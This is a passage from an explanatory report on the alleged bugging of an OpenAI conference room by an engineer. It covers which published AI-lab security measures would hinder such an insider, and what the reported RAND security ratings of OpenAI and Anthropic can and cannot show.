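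Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October, citing a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Five weeks later Tse released him on a $1 million bond. The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release, with a hearing due on 3 December.

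It is therefore too early to call this a case of a recruited insider. A job offer from a royal is recruitment in the ordinary sense, but the engineer who receives it might plant a recorder on his own initiative, on instructions, or not at all. The bail decision doesn't settle the question either, because Tse was deciding whether Alfozan could wait for trial at home.

### Which measures would hinder a hidden recorder

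Most of the strongest measures in the published frameworks control a very large file, the model weights. A recorder in a meeting room captures speech without accessing that file. A transcript of the recording would be small enough to pass under RAND's output limits, and a recorder with its own memory card doesn't need the network.

The table applies measures from the frameworks to the act that prosecutors allege.

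| Measure | Where it appears | Likely effect on a hidden recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate limits | RAND's SL3, Anthropic, EU Code | None, if the recorder stores its own data |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | RAND's SL3, Anthropic | None |
| Interfaces that keep staff from reading weights | RAND's SL3 | None |
| Background checks | RAND's SL3, Google's level 2+, EU Code | Small, unless a check turned up something worrying |
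| Duty to report foreign contacts | SL5 draft, for more sensitive jobs | Could have revealed the alleged messages, if he had reported them |
| Software that flags unusual behaviour | Insights report, from ISL3 | Could have flagged questions about executives' meetings |
| Ban on microphones and wireless devices | SL5 draft's protected rooms | Strong, but only for meetings held in such a room |

Behavioural monitoring might have given the earliest warning. Bot Mutiny reports that the BBC dated the questions about rooms and meetings to between 17 August and 16 September, so the first came more than six weeks before OpenAI found the device. Any one question could be innocent, since engineers need to find meeting rooms. A monitoring system would have to detect that one engineer kept asking where executives and outside partners met, because flagging every such question would produce more false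 alarms than the security team could handle.

Compartments, the main defence for research ideas, would help less than usual because executives discuss several secret projects together. A recorder in their conference room could collect material from several compartments even if its owner were cleared for none of them.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw the case as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. The allegations support this most clearly for the internal AI tool, which prosecutors say helped an engineer find documents about executives' travel. The support is less clear for the room, because OpenAI was already watching when Alfozan got in on 5 October and may have preferred to see who came back.

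Former employees have made a broader complaint. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described wide internal access. The company kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred snooping, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the model weights.

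If both accounts are right, OpenAI guarded its weights more closely than its research and plans. Most of the frameworks also focus on protecting weights. This difference in protection may also explain why someone would use a recorder. An engineer with access to the code could already read a good deal about how the models work, but couldn't learn from it what executives were telling a foreign minister.

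OpenAI's public statements about insiders are general. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told the reporters that it invests heavily in protection against "insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states", and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The EU Code and California's law set out more specific duties, but these mainly concern model weights, so OpenAI could meet nearly all of them without keeping a recorder out of its conference room.

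In August, before the company found the device, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Will DePue, a researcher who had left in April, doubted that such efforts would last under competitive pressure, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### The reported ratings

On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found both OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) repeats the finding that both companies were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), the *Financial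 Times* attributed the finding to two people familiar with the matter. The reviews are not public, and Reuters said it could not independently verify the story.

Accounts of the story describe the two companies' security levels differently, and the difference matters for insider threats. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below level 3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". SL2, the next level down, does not aim to stop insiders. A company at SL3 should be likely to stop a senior researcher from stealing model weights, but one just below it may have most of the necessary controls or may lack the ones that would stop that researcher.

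Anthropic disputed the story's account of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That reply is also the clearest public statement of who did the reviews. Faisal reports no reply from OpenAI on the substance. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their warnings about risk, and that the government should require them to do more.

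RAND's lack of access probably weakens its assessment of insider threats more than its assessment of outside hackers. An outside reviewer can learn something from a company's internet-facing systems and past breaches, but will find it much harder to see how many engineers can copy the weights, how carefully a second person checks each request, or whether anyone has quietly obtained an exception. RAND's reviewers may have interviewed staff about these things, but the coverage doesn't describe their method.

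The coverage also contains very little about insiders. SL3 is meant to stop a company's own staff as well as criminal hackers, yet Faisal describes it as protection against cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) concentrates on state hackers. This emphasis is natural for a story about China, but the states that SL4 is designed to resist can also bribe engineers or place their own in the company, so a company that falls short of SL4 may be exposed to insiders as well as hacking.

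Faisal mentions insiders only when citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. There, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, along with states that use new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security against them. If Anthropic still uses its 2025 definition, "sophisticated" covers any engineer who can get access to the systems that process weights.

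Such engineers include the senior researcher RAND uses as its example of an SL3 insider. Anthropic therefore does not claim to meet the insider half of SL3, which fits a rating of "just below" better than "at". Its two-party control would still hinder such an engineer, but a reviewer could not credit Anthropic with SL3 based on its published commitments.

### How much the case and the ratings can show

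Whatever happens to Alfozan in court, the recorder shows that someone with evident access to the building got a listening device into a room where executives of a leading AI company discussed confidential work. If the allegations are true, an engineer with a well-paid job was willing to risk prison to learn what was said there.

The case does not show how common such attempts are. If they occur at random and independently, one observed case is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period. This range covers only the attempts that become public. A sweep can find a recorder but not what a researcher remembers of a conversation.

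Remote attacks from the same months don't allow a useful comparison either. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported in September that people in a bug-hunting programme had used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI's product. This shows that a remote break-in was possible, but companies run these programmes to find flaws before criminals do. One invited intrusion and one alleged bugging can't establish which threat is larger, especially since neither is known to have reached any weights.

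Earlier prosecutions show that the conference-room case isn't the first of its kind. In 2024, the Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer named Ding of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. Years earlier, in the department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of looking up users' private information for Saudi officials. The three cases involve different targets and methods. Limits on outgoing data and alerts about unusual copying might have helped in the Google case, whereas the relevant question in the Twitter case was who could open users' accounts.

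The ratings are even less useful for judging whether insiders or hackers pose the greater risk, because each company gets one grade for both. Suppose one company would stop nearly every criminal gang but lets any of 200 engineers, acting alone, copy its weights, while another has strict two-person rules but leaves its servers unpatched for months. A reviewer could reasonably place both just below SL3.
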